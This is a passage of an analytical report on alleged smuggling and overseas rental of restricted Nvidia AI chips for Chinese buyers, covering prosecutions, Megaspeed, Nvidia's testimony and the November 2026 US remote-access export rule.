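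The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account, which no court has tested. Brokers with customers in China worked with Liaw and Chang, who told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then sent them on to China. Super Micro's compliance staff approved the orders because documents presented Company-1 as the final user.

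Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and press reports often describe that whole amount as smuggled. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, a figure that covers only the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. They clearly believe the total was higher, but their announcement doesn't give one, and its other details point in different directions. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers". At $500,000 each, $510 million would buy about a thousand servers and $2.5 billion about five thousand, so the remark fits the smaller sum better. But prosecutors also say the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in Company-1's warehouses, far more than they would have needed to stand in for a few hundred missing machines.

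The replicas were meant for inspectors. Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China. Both checks relied on people looking at machines in a warehouse. A test of whether the chips were switched on, and roughly where, would have been much harder to pass because a replica can't run software.

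Another warning sign, detectable without a site visit, was the buyer's apparent lack of data-centre space. Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm that said it was building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports officials' complaint that OBON had nowhere near the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required. That figure is plausible, since an eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts and five thousand of them would need some 70 megawatts before cooling. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and not a "red flag", and that servers help young companies raise money for buildings. This is a fair answer for a new company's first order, but a weaker one for purchases that reached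 $2.5 billion over two years, by which time someone could have asked to see the buildings.

The alleged insiders' role affects who earns the circumvention rent. If the charges are true, getting an order past the maker's compliance team was one of the hard steps, and Liaw and Chang were in a position to help with it. Prosecutors say the motive was to increase sales and revenue. An executive could gain from that through bonuses or a higher share price without taking any of the Chinese price premium. Prosecutors did not state in the announcement what any of the three earned.

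### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. That total includes chips that may never have arrived. Across the whole investigation, which officials called Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

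Hsu and Hao Global also received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China to help fund the scheme. The buyers, or somebody acting for them, were thus putting up money in advance, which affects how the profit is divided. In the model of illegal markets by Becker and colleagues, the price must compensate suppliers for the cargo they expect to lose. If the customer has already paid, the customer bears some of that loss, and an intermediary with little capital can accept a smaller margin than the risk of seizure would suggest.

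The U.S. Department of Justice announced unproven accusations against two other men in December 2025. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing computer-services company, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors say each conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. In Gong's case, others allegedly bought the chips through straw purchasers (people or firms that buy in their own name for somebody else) and told the sellers that the customers were American or in countries that needed no licence. The chips then allegedly went to American warehouses, where Gong's workers prepared them for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the goods for the Hong Kong firm and, after federal officers detained some of the goods, discussed what story would get them released.

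Unlike the trade through Company-1, part of this alleged trade began with sales that looked domestic. A seller in California needs no export licence to supply a customer in New York, so adding Malaysia or Thailand to the list of controlled destinations does little to stop these sales. Customs officers have to catch the goods as they leave the country, by recognising a valuable shipment despite its false description.

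### Greg Lui and the Malaysian shipping companies

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles called EarthMade, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a three-count indictment alleging that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government.

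Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought servers from American manufacturers, named permissible customers in the paperwork, and shipped the machines to Malaysia or Singapore and then to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) cites one order in the indictment for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. The servers contained H100s, and if each held the usual eight, EarthMade was paying about $35,000 a chip. A diverter pays the normal price and makes the unusual profit later, so that price would not have alarmed the manufacturer.

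Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. This is unusual because exporters normally pay shipping companies. A freight firm may have an innocent reason to pay for goods, such as buying them for a client, but $176 million in ten months is a large sum for that kind of service. A bank could have noticed the payments more easily than a server maker, which would see only EarthMade's orders and its payments for them.

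The arrest came about two years after the main events. Smugglers who consider punishment will discount a prison sentence that is uncertain and years away, so long delays weaken deterrence even if the courts are severe. Delays also mean that a new indictment describes the market as it was years earlier. Lui's alleged trade took place before the H20 ban, the AI Diffusion Rule and the very high prices of 2026.

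### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the largest case by volume, but officials have proved less in it than in any other. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the company began in 2023 as an offshore unit set up in Singapore by the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road. Its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang), was little known in the industry but committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

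Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while the published tally of chips at its sites is about 86,000. Suspicion has lasted because of this difference of about 50,000, but the difference doesn't prove diversion. A company can have chips in storage, in transit or at an uncounted site, or sell some lawfully to a customer in a permitted country. An inventory with serial numbers could settle the matter. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its stock, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*, and Malaysian officials are investigating whether chips imported for or through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, were later re-exported.

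The American inquiry has been slow. The Legal 500 sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The joint statement of 16 November 2026 announced no charges.

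A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and will generally not get one. Listing requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the stated ground as a "significant risk" of the seven listed companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which a company can meet without having diverted anything. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, as has Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, whose Singapore unit Apex is also on the list.

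Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, doubted that the listing would have any effect, noting that it left out a special provision for foreign-made goods and that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most important chips, though weaker ones may not be covered. In any case, the listing came seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

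Apex was linked to Megaspeed through a 2024 loan to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. The 2023 headquarters test is based on where a buyer's parent company is, and a lender is not a parent, even if it could take over everything the borrower owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects data centres and exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control from China. Whether a secured loan amounts to control will depend on its terms, which a server maker rarely sees.

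In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported on Chinese loan documents that listed restricted Nvidia machines at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. One borrower pledged a GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips, for a loan of 96 million yuan. Another described a GB200 server when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers to machines it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the machines had reached Shanghai.

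This is good evidence that restricted servers went from Malaysia to China, but it does not yet show that Megaspeed sent them. The borrower with the GB300 rack has ties to Megaspeed but says these are ordinary business ties, and Gigabyte's shipments left months after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. The lenders accepted contraband as collateral and recorded it in official filings, so they evidently expected no trouble from the Chinese authorities and thought they could resell the machines if the borrower defaulted. Buyers who can borrow against smuggled servers can also pay smugglers more for them.

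### What C4ADS could trace in public records

Researchers without a prosecutor's powers find far smaller sums. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. Its results, published in September, describe three routes.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were small items in contracts worth millions of dollars, and the companies that supplied them lacked the credentials one would expect for such work.

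On the second route, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than one of the H100 servers in the Lui case. The third route is corporate ownership, and its main example is Megaspeed, whose imports C4ADS puts at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. That figure covers all of Megaspeed's imports, which can't all be assumed to have gone to China, so it shouldn't be added to the totals for the other two routes.

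The first two routes together come to about $15 million, 3 per cent of what prosecutors say Company-1's servers were worth in a few weeks of 2025. Much of the difference comes from gaps in the records. C4ADS counted a chip only when a document named it, and careful smugglers leave chip names off customs forms. Hsu admitted to misclassifying his goods, so a search for Nvidia products in trade data would probably have missed his shipments. The university purchases also cover only about six months, and private data-centre companies, unlike public universities, don't have to publish their purchases.

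The court figures are also high because prosecutors have limited staff and prefer big cases, and because once they have a suspect they can trace every order through bank records and messages. Their totals may include purchases and failed attempts as well as deliveries. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. This must be true, but nobody can scale the findings up to a total because the share of shipments that are honestly labeled is unknown. The study does show small buyers, such as a laboratory that wants four chips, who will never appear in a $300 million indictment.

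### Nvidia's changing account

In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then, Nvidia had barred sales to Megaspeed for five months. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators read the remark back to him on 3 December 2026, and that he defended it as truthful based on what Nvidia's investigations had found at the time.

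At the hearing, he took a different position: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything or broken the export rules. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he first suspected diversion "around 2025".

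Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had stopped sales to Megaspeed after it blocked some inspections of shipments. Nvidia's failure to find proof means little, because Megaspeed refused some of the inspections that might have produced it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

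Huang testified as chief executive. He had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on national security and export controls, and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. After Teter's testimony the day before, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

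Nvidia's incentives help explain why it was slow to investigate diversion. It receives the same price for a chip whether the chip stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen, so diversion brings it extra sales but none of the premium that buyers in China pay. Investigating more closely would reduce those sales and make Nvidia more likely to acquire the knowledge that creates legal liability. This does not show that anyone at Nvidia approved of smuggling, but regulators should not expect the company to search its customers' warehouses diligently unless it is required to.

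### Undetected trade, margins and other rules

Court records cover only smugglers who were caught, and they probably differ from those who weren't. American prosecutors most easily reach people in the United States. All four defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* lived there, as did Hsu and Lui. A server can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian customer and then to Shanghai, possibly without any American handling it. Gigabyte's machines were discovered because a borrower wrote a serial number in a loan document. Other governments have begun to prosecute such cases. Taiwan indicted nine people over B300 exports in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

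The Commerce Department says its penalties across all export-control cases have grown eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A rising number of cases could mean that smuggling has increased or that more agents are investigating the same amount of it.

The cases also reveal little about typical profits, because calculating a profit requires the purchase price, resale price and costs for the same servers. The Super Micro charges include what Company-1 paid. The Lui charges include the total value of the servers and some of the money received, but the two figures cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other would not give the profit. Sentencing may eventually provide a figure for Hao Global, whose maximum penalty is twice its gross gain from the offence. A court that relied on this limit would have to calculate the gain, but the result would cover only one company that was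 caught.

A prosecution also cannot show what the same people would have done under a different rule. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), President Trump said on the day officials announced Operation Gatekeeper that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. Some of Hsu's customers might have bought H200s lawfully if that policy had come a year earlier. Others might have failed to get approval, or preferred a supplier who asked no questions. These alternatives were irrelevant to Hsu's guilty plea, which establishes what he did.

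The $510 million burst of shipments in the Super Micro case may reflect either an increase in smuggling or shipments brought forward by a few weeks. It came just after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and under the earlier model, the loss of a lawful substitute should have drawn more servers into the illegal market. But companies also expected the AI Diffusion Rule to take effect in mid-May, with a licence requirement for Southeast Asia, which gave anyone using that route good reason to ship early. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require Company-1's shipments for the months before and after the burst, and prosecutors have published a total only for the burst itself.

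## Renting restricted chips in overseas data centres

For most of the time since 2022, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them. It could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and run them from an office in Beijing, until BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Why rental was lawful

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and technical information, so whether a chip needed a licence depended on where it was going and who was buying it. A cloud company that lets a customer run programs on its machines sends the customer none of these things. BIS made this point in old advice that WilmerHale quotes. After the 2023 rule, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could not buy an H100 without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned company could buy one, install it in Johor and let the subsidiary use it remotely.

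For a developer in Beijing, renting chips in Johor for a few months can be nearly as good as owning them, because the results can be sent anywhere even though the chips stay there. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a single hard drive.

BIS now says that some of these rentals were illegal all along. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS argues that this wording always covered a Chinese company that bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

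Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions "contestable", with some reason. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed them. Crowell & Moring notes that in its May 2026 guidance, BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had. Still, BIS's reading isn't absurd, since a Chinese company that leases every chip in a building for most of the chips' useful life has effectively bought them. A small tenant in a shared building was within the law on either reading.

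### From purchase to remote use

The buyer of the chips is often a "neocloud", a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It may sign up a large customer first, because banks will lend against a long lease. It then orders servers from a maker such as Dell or Super Micro and installs them in a data centre. It may not own the building, since many landlords offer colocation, in which they supply the floor space, power and cooling but don't run the machines. The customer's engineers connect over the internet, upload their data, train a model and download its weights.

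The Wall Street Journal described one such chain in November 2025. Aivres, a server maker in California, sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. The chips went to a data centre in Jakarta for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The arrangement required no shell company or false label. The same deal would need a licence today for two reasons. Shipments to Indonesia now require one, and the chips total about 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the new limit on what a data centre may provide to Chinese companies.

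The owner of the chips and its lenders earn the profit that would otherwise go to a smuggler. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks prices at more than 200 data-centre companies, found that renting one B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. At that rate, an eight-chip server in constant use would bring in about $500,000 a year, and the server costs roughly $600,000 to buy in the United States. Renting out chips is still a good business after paying for electricity, staff, the building and interest, even though long leases probably cost less than that hourly rate.

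Only part of the profit is a circumvention rent, however, because an American or Malaysian tenant would have paid for the same chips. The circumvention rent is the extra amount the owner earns from a Chinese tenant compared with the next best one. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the index fell 7 per cent between the end of October, when it was $7.72, and 24 November, as operators that had lost Chinese tenants offered their chips to Americans. If that fall reflects the full gain from renting to Chinese tenants, the circumvention rent is about $37,000 per server per year. A smuggler who sells one server at the $3.4 million asking price in China gains about $2.8 million from the price gap. The comparison is rough because the index doesn't show what Chinese tenants paid, but it fits the expectation that competition between data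 centres keeps this kind of rent low.

The same figures show why rental kept buyers out of the grey market. For the price of that one smuggled server, a Chinese company could have rented eight B300s abroad for nearly seven years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Renting also avoided the risk of seizure and of having no manufacturer support when a machine broke.

### Known rentals and the unknown total

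The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with a suitcase containing fifteen hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre there, and carrying the drives was quicker than sending the data over the internet. If the servers held eight H100s each, the cluster had 2,400 chips and a combined TPP of 38 million. A company that goes to this much trouble is training a substantial model. If it can rent 300 servers, it has little need to smuggle them.

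The White House has said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, used high-end chips in Thailand. Whether anyone broke a rule depends partly on how much of the hardware Moonshot used. It could lawfully have rented a modest share of a Thai company's machines, but under BIS's interpretation of the rules, the owner would have needed a licence if Moonshot was the main user.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has rented Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*. It also planned to lease advanced computing power from Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, puts the bank credit involved at about $500 million. That would buy roughly 800 B300 servers at American prices, although the credit may have covered only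 part of the project or paid for other things.

Nobody has published a firm estimate of the total capacity Chinese companies rent. BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that his ministry has no details of the Chinese customers of the country's data centres. Operators had never had to disclose those details, and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, added that colocation landlords may know little about who uses the machines in their buildings.

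Without such records, people rely on conflicting impressions. The Financial Times says that Chinese demand has fuelled the region's data-centre boom. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, as saying that Western companies dominate the country's largest cloud facilities and mostly use them for their own purposes. Both could be right if the Western companies run the biggest sites and the neoclouds serve Chinese tenants from smaller ones. Nvidia's accounts also give little indication of where the chips ended up. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72 per cent, but this includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

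The known leases cover at least several thousand chips, and the true number is probably many times higher. Megaspeed alone had some 86,000 chips at its known sites, though its tenants and their shares of the chips are not public.

### Earlier attempts to control cloud access

The US government had tried for some time to limit rentals, mostly indirectly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large models. This would have given the government information without stopping any rentals. The AI Diffusion Rule, a year later, would have limited the supply of chips to foreign data centres. According to the National Law Review, it would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House equated to about 1,700 advanced GPUs.

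When the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance telling exporters to look harder at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. Its warning signs include a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered, and officials later said this of OBON. In January 2026, BIS made screening against unauthorised remote access a condition of the H200 sales it was prepared to license.

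The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would give the agency explicit authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule without the bill, so a court challenge could weaken the rule.

Nvidia also acted before the government did. Early in November 2026 it told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) called this change a quota. The figure is so close to BIS's 50 per cent test that Nvidia probably knew or guessed how BIS was about to interpret the 2023 rule.

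### The terms of the November 2026 rule

Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

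An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites the rounder figure of 750. The limit is 95 ordinary H100 servers, but it takes far fewer of the newer chips to exceed it, either 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Three of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each with 72 chips, are just below the limit, and a fourth exceeds it.

**Linked data centres.** The rule counts the capacity of several buildings together if they share workloads and resources, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing one Chinese customer's chips among such buildings. As WilmerHale reads it, the rule also adds together the capacity provided to every covered company that the site serves, so ten Chinese tenants cannot have 12 million TPP each.

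The limit covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company, which includes indirect use. If a Singaporean firm rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese client, that counts as Chinese use. The same is true if the firm supplies such a client with finished models, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. This includes ownership short of a majority, because BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from spinning off a subsidiary and renting through it. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This is much stricter than the usual knowledge rule, which requires the government to show that the supplier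 was aware.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose a neocloud in Japan buys 1,000 H100s for a Japanese bank and rents them to ByteDance two years later. Although the chips haven't moved, the rule treats the change as a transfer within the country, so the neocloud needs a licence. Suppliers must warn buyers about this at the time of sale. The licence requirement also applies to foreign data centres that American companies own and to operators who had no part in importing the chips.

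Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule does not define "significant", though lawyers assume it means about 12 million TPP. The rule says those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that need more Nvidia chips, but those that already have all the chips they want have less to lose, unless BIS treats the continued rental itself as a violation.

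**Recommender systems.** The rule's exemption for recommender systems covers only computing power that has no other use, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The software must not generate text, images, video or code. ByteDance might be able to rent chips under this exemption to rank TikTok videos, but not to run a chatbot.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips will be used for, and covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports on the chips, the quantities and the parties. BIS decides the other applications case by case. It considers how good the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American investigators, according to a summary in the National Law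 Review (2026).

The rules are milder for the United Arab Emirates. Under a separate rule of July 2026, chips going there need a licence unless all the parties are on a list of approved companies, and BIS presumes that it will approve the remaining applications. The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies still applies there, as it does everywhere outside the United States.

The rule is also interim, so it is already in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Shipments in transit when it was published had 30 days to arrive.

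### The first reactions

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA. The people who described the halt did not know whether it was temporary. Some sellers went further than the rule requires. They were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any of their capacity to Chinese clients, according to a CNBC report cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. A seller that can be presumed to know about forbidden uses has good reason to prefer a customer with no Chinese tenants to one that promises to stay below 12 million TPP.

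Chips meant for Chinese tenants came on the market within days. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said that sellers had offered thousands of B300s since 16 November, and that one had given the rule as its reason. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* also cites Duhamel for the surge, and his business benefits from publicity about it. However, a second source told CNBC much the same. Many of the chips seem to have been new and not yet installed, as the sellers had intended them for data centres that would serve Chinese companies.

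The fall in rental prices is weaker evidence. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, attributed it to the sudden supply from Asian operators, but also said that prices had fallen during October, before the BIS announcement. Nvidia's 51 per cent quota came between the October fall and that announcement. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58 per cent more to rent than a year earlier, so operators that lost Chinese tenants were looking for new ones in a strong market.

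The immediate difficulty for cloud companies was working out how to apply for a licence. An executive at one provider complained to the Financial Times that companies faced a 90-day deadline without any guidance. The same article describes the licence as something a cloud company gets by proving that it has no restricted users, but according to the lawyers, a company needs the licence to keep such users. If cloud companies share the newspaper's misunderstanding, some may apply for licences they don't need. Some of the bankers behind the Aolani project stopped issuing the credit without waiting for clarification, and ByteDance was considering whether to drop the deal.

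Malaysia's government said it would comply but has been vague about how. Johari told Reuters that operators should follow the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and said he had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington what the rule means for services to third parties and promised to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once he had an answer. The government plans to make data centres declare how many controlled GPUs they import, but it does not expect to introduce the bill until 2027, after the American deadline.

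On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking mainly about where companies may export chips they make in Malaysia. The November rule is about chips coming in and who uses them, so it is unclear from the speech whether Malaysia would help enforce it against a Chinese-owned tenant. BIS has some leverage, because it says it may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies if a country tolerates evasion.

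The rule seems unlikely to do serious harm to Malaysia's economy. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that it could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, assuming a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called American claims that his country had excess capacity "misguided and wrong". The Chinese government threatened countermeasures.

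### What could replace the lost rentals

Small rentals remain lawful, and they can provide enough computing power to train a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. A cluster of 757 H100s, the largest the limit allows, could do that much work in about five months. V3 was one of the best open models when it came out, but two years later the leading developers use far more computing power, and a company that needs five months for each attempt will fall behind.

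Splitting a large training run among many small clusters is hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Clusters that share the work over a network may also count as linked data centres. Small clusters are better suited to answering users' questions with a finished model, since each server can handle its own users. The limit is therefore a much greater obstacle to training new models than to running existing ones.

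If each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects rented just under 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, and none of the projects were linked, they would provide about 89,000 H100-equivalents in total. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, because some projects are unfinished and many have no AI chips. New chips for them would also need a licence unless the buyer was American-owned. If sellers refused customers with any Chinese tenants, only the chips already installed would be available to rent.

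A Chinese company might instead rent through a chain of resellers. A data centre in Tokyo could sell capacity to a firm in Singapore, which sells it to a firm in Dubai, whose real owner is in Shenzhen. The rule clearly forbids this above the limit, but it might go unnoticed. Each company checks the customer directly below it, so a false declaration of ownership can pass through several honest firms. Even careful sellers could then believe that the final tenant is Emirati.

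A tenant is harder to hide than a shipment in one respect, because a diverted server only has to get past customs once. A tenant has to log in and pay its bills for months, and its engineers will ask for help when something breaks. The operator of the machines can see some of this activity, though a colocation landlord generally can't. An operator with empty racks may not look closely, because it needs the customers.

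Data centres in the United States are an alternative because the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips that never left the country, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company may be able to rent 5,000 B300s in Texas even when it needs a licence to rent 223 in Johor. American cloud companies may turn away such customers to avoid political trouble, and the Remote Access Security Act could close this route. For now, Asian operators are offering their capacity to American buyers, which could free chips in the United States for Chinese tenants. BIS could also restore some of the lost rentals by approving licences, since it reviews applications from data centres case by case and has not said which ones it will approve.

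Companies that can't rent chips abroad have more reason to buy smuggled servers inside China, although these are more expensive. Another lawful source closed at the same time, as Nvidia said by 20 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The rule may also have briefly made smuggling easier, because it left servers in Southeast Asia without their intended tenants. The owners can now rent them to an American tenant at a slightly lower rent or sell them to a buyer who will pay several times the normal price. Most will presumably choose the American tenant, but the few who sell could still supply many servers.

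Advertisements show that some traders want this business, but not that they can deliver. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) reports that on 12 October Foshan Runli Technology advertised 80 eight-chip B300 servers, which it said were in Malaysia and could be sent to Russia through Hong Kong. WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisements, could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped a restricted chip. The offer came five weeks before the rule, so it can't be a response to it. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor who spoke to the South China Morning Post after the rule said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

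It is unknown how much of the lost rental capacity these other routes replace (the offset rate). Existing tenants can stay until 17 February 2027 while their landlords apply for licences, so much of the loss has not happened yet. Measuring the offset rate will also require knowing how much capacity Chinese companies rented before, and Malaysia's ministry only began collecting that information in November.

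## Grey-market prices and how they moved when policy changed

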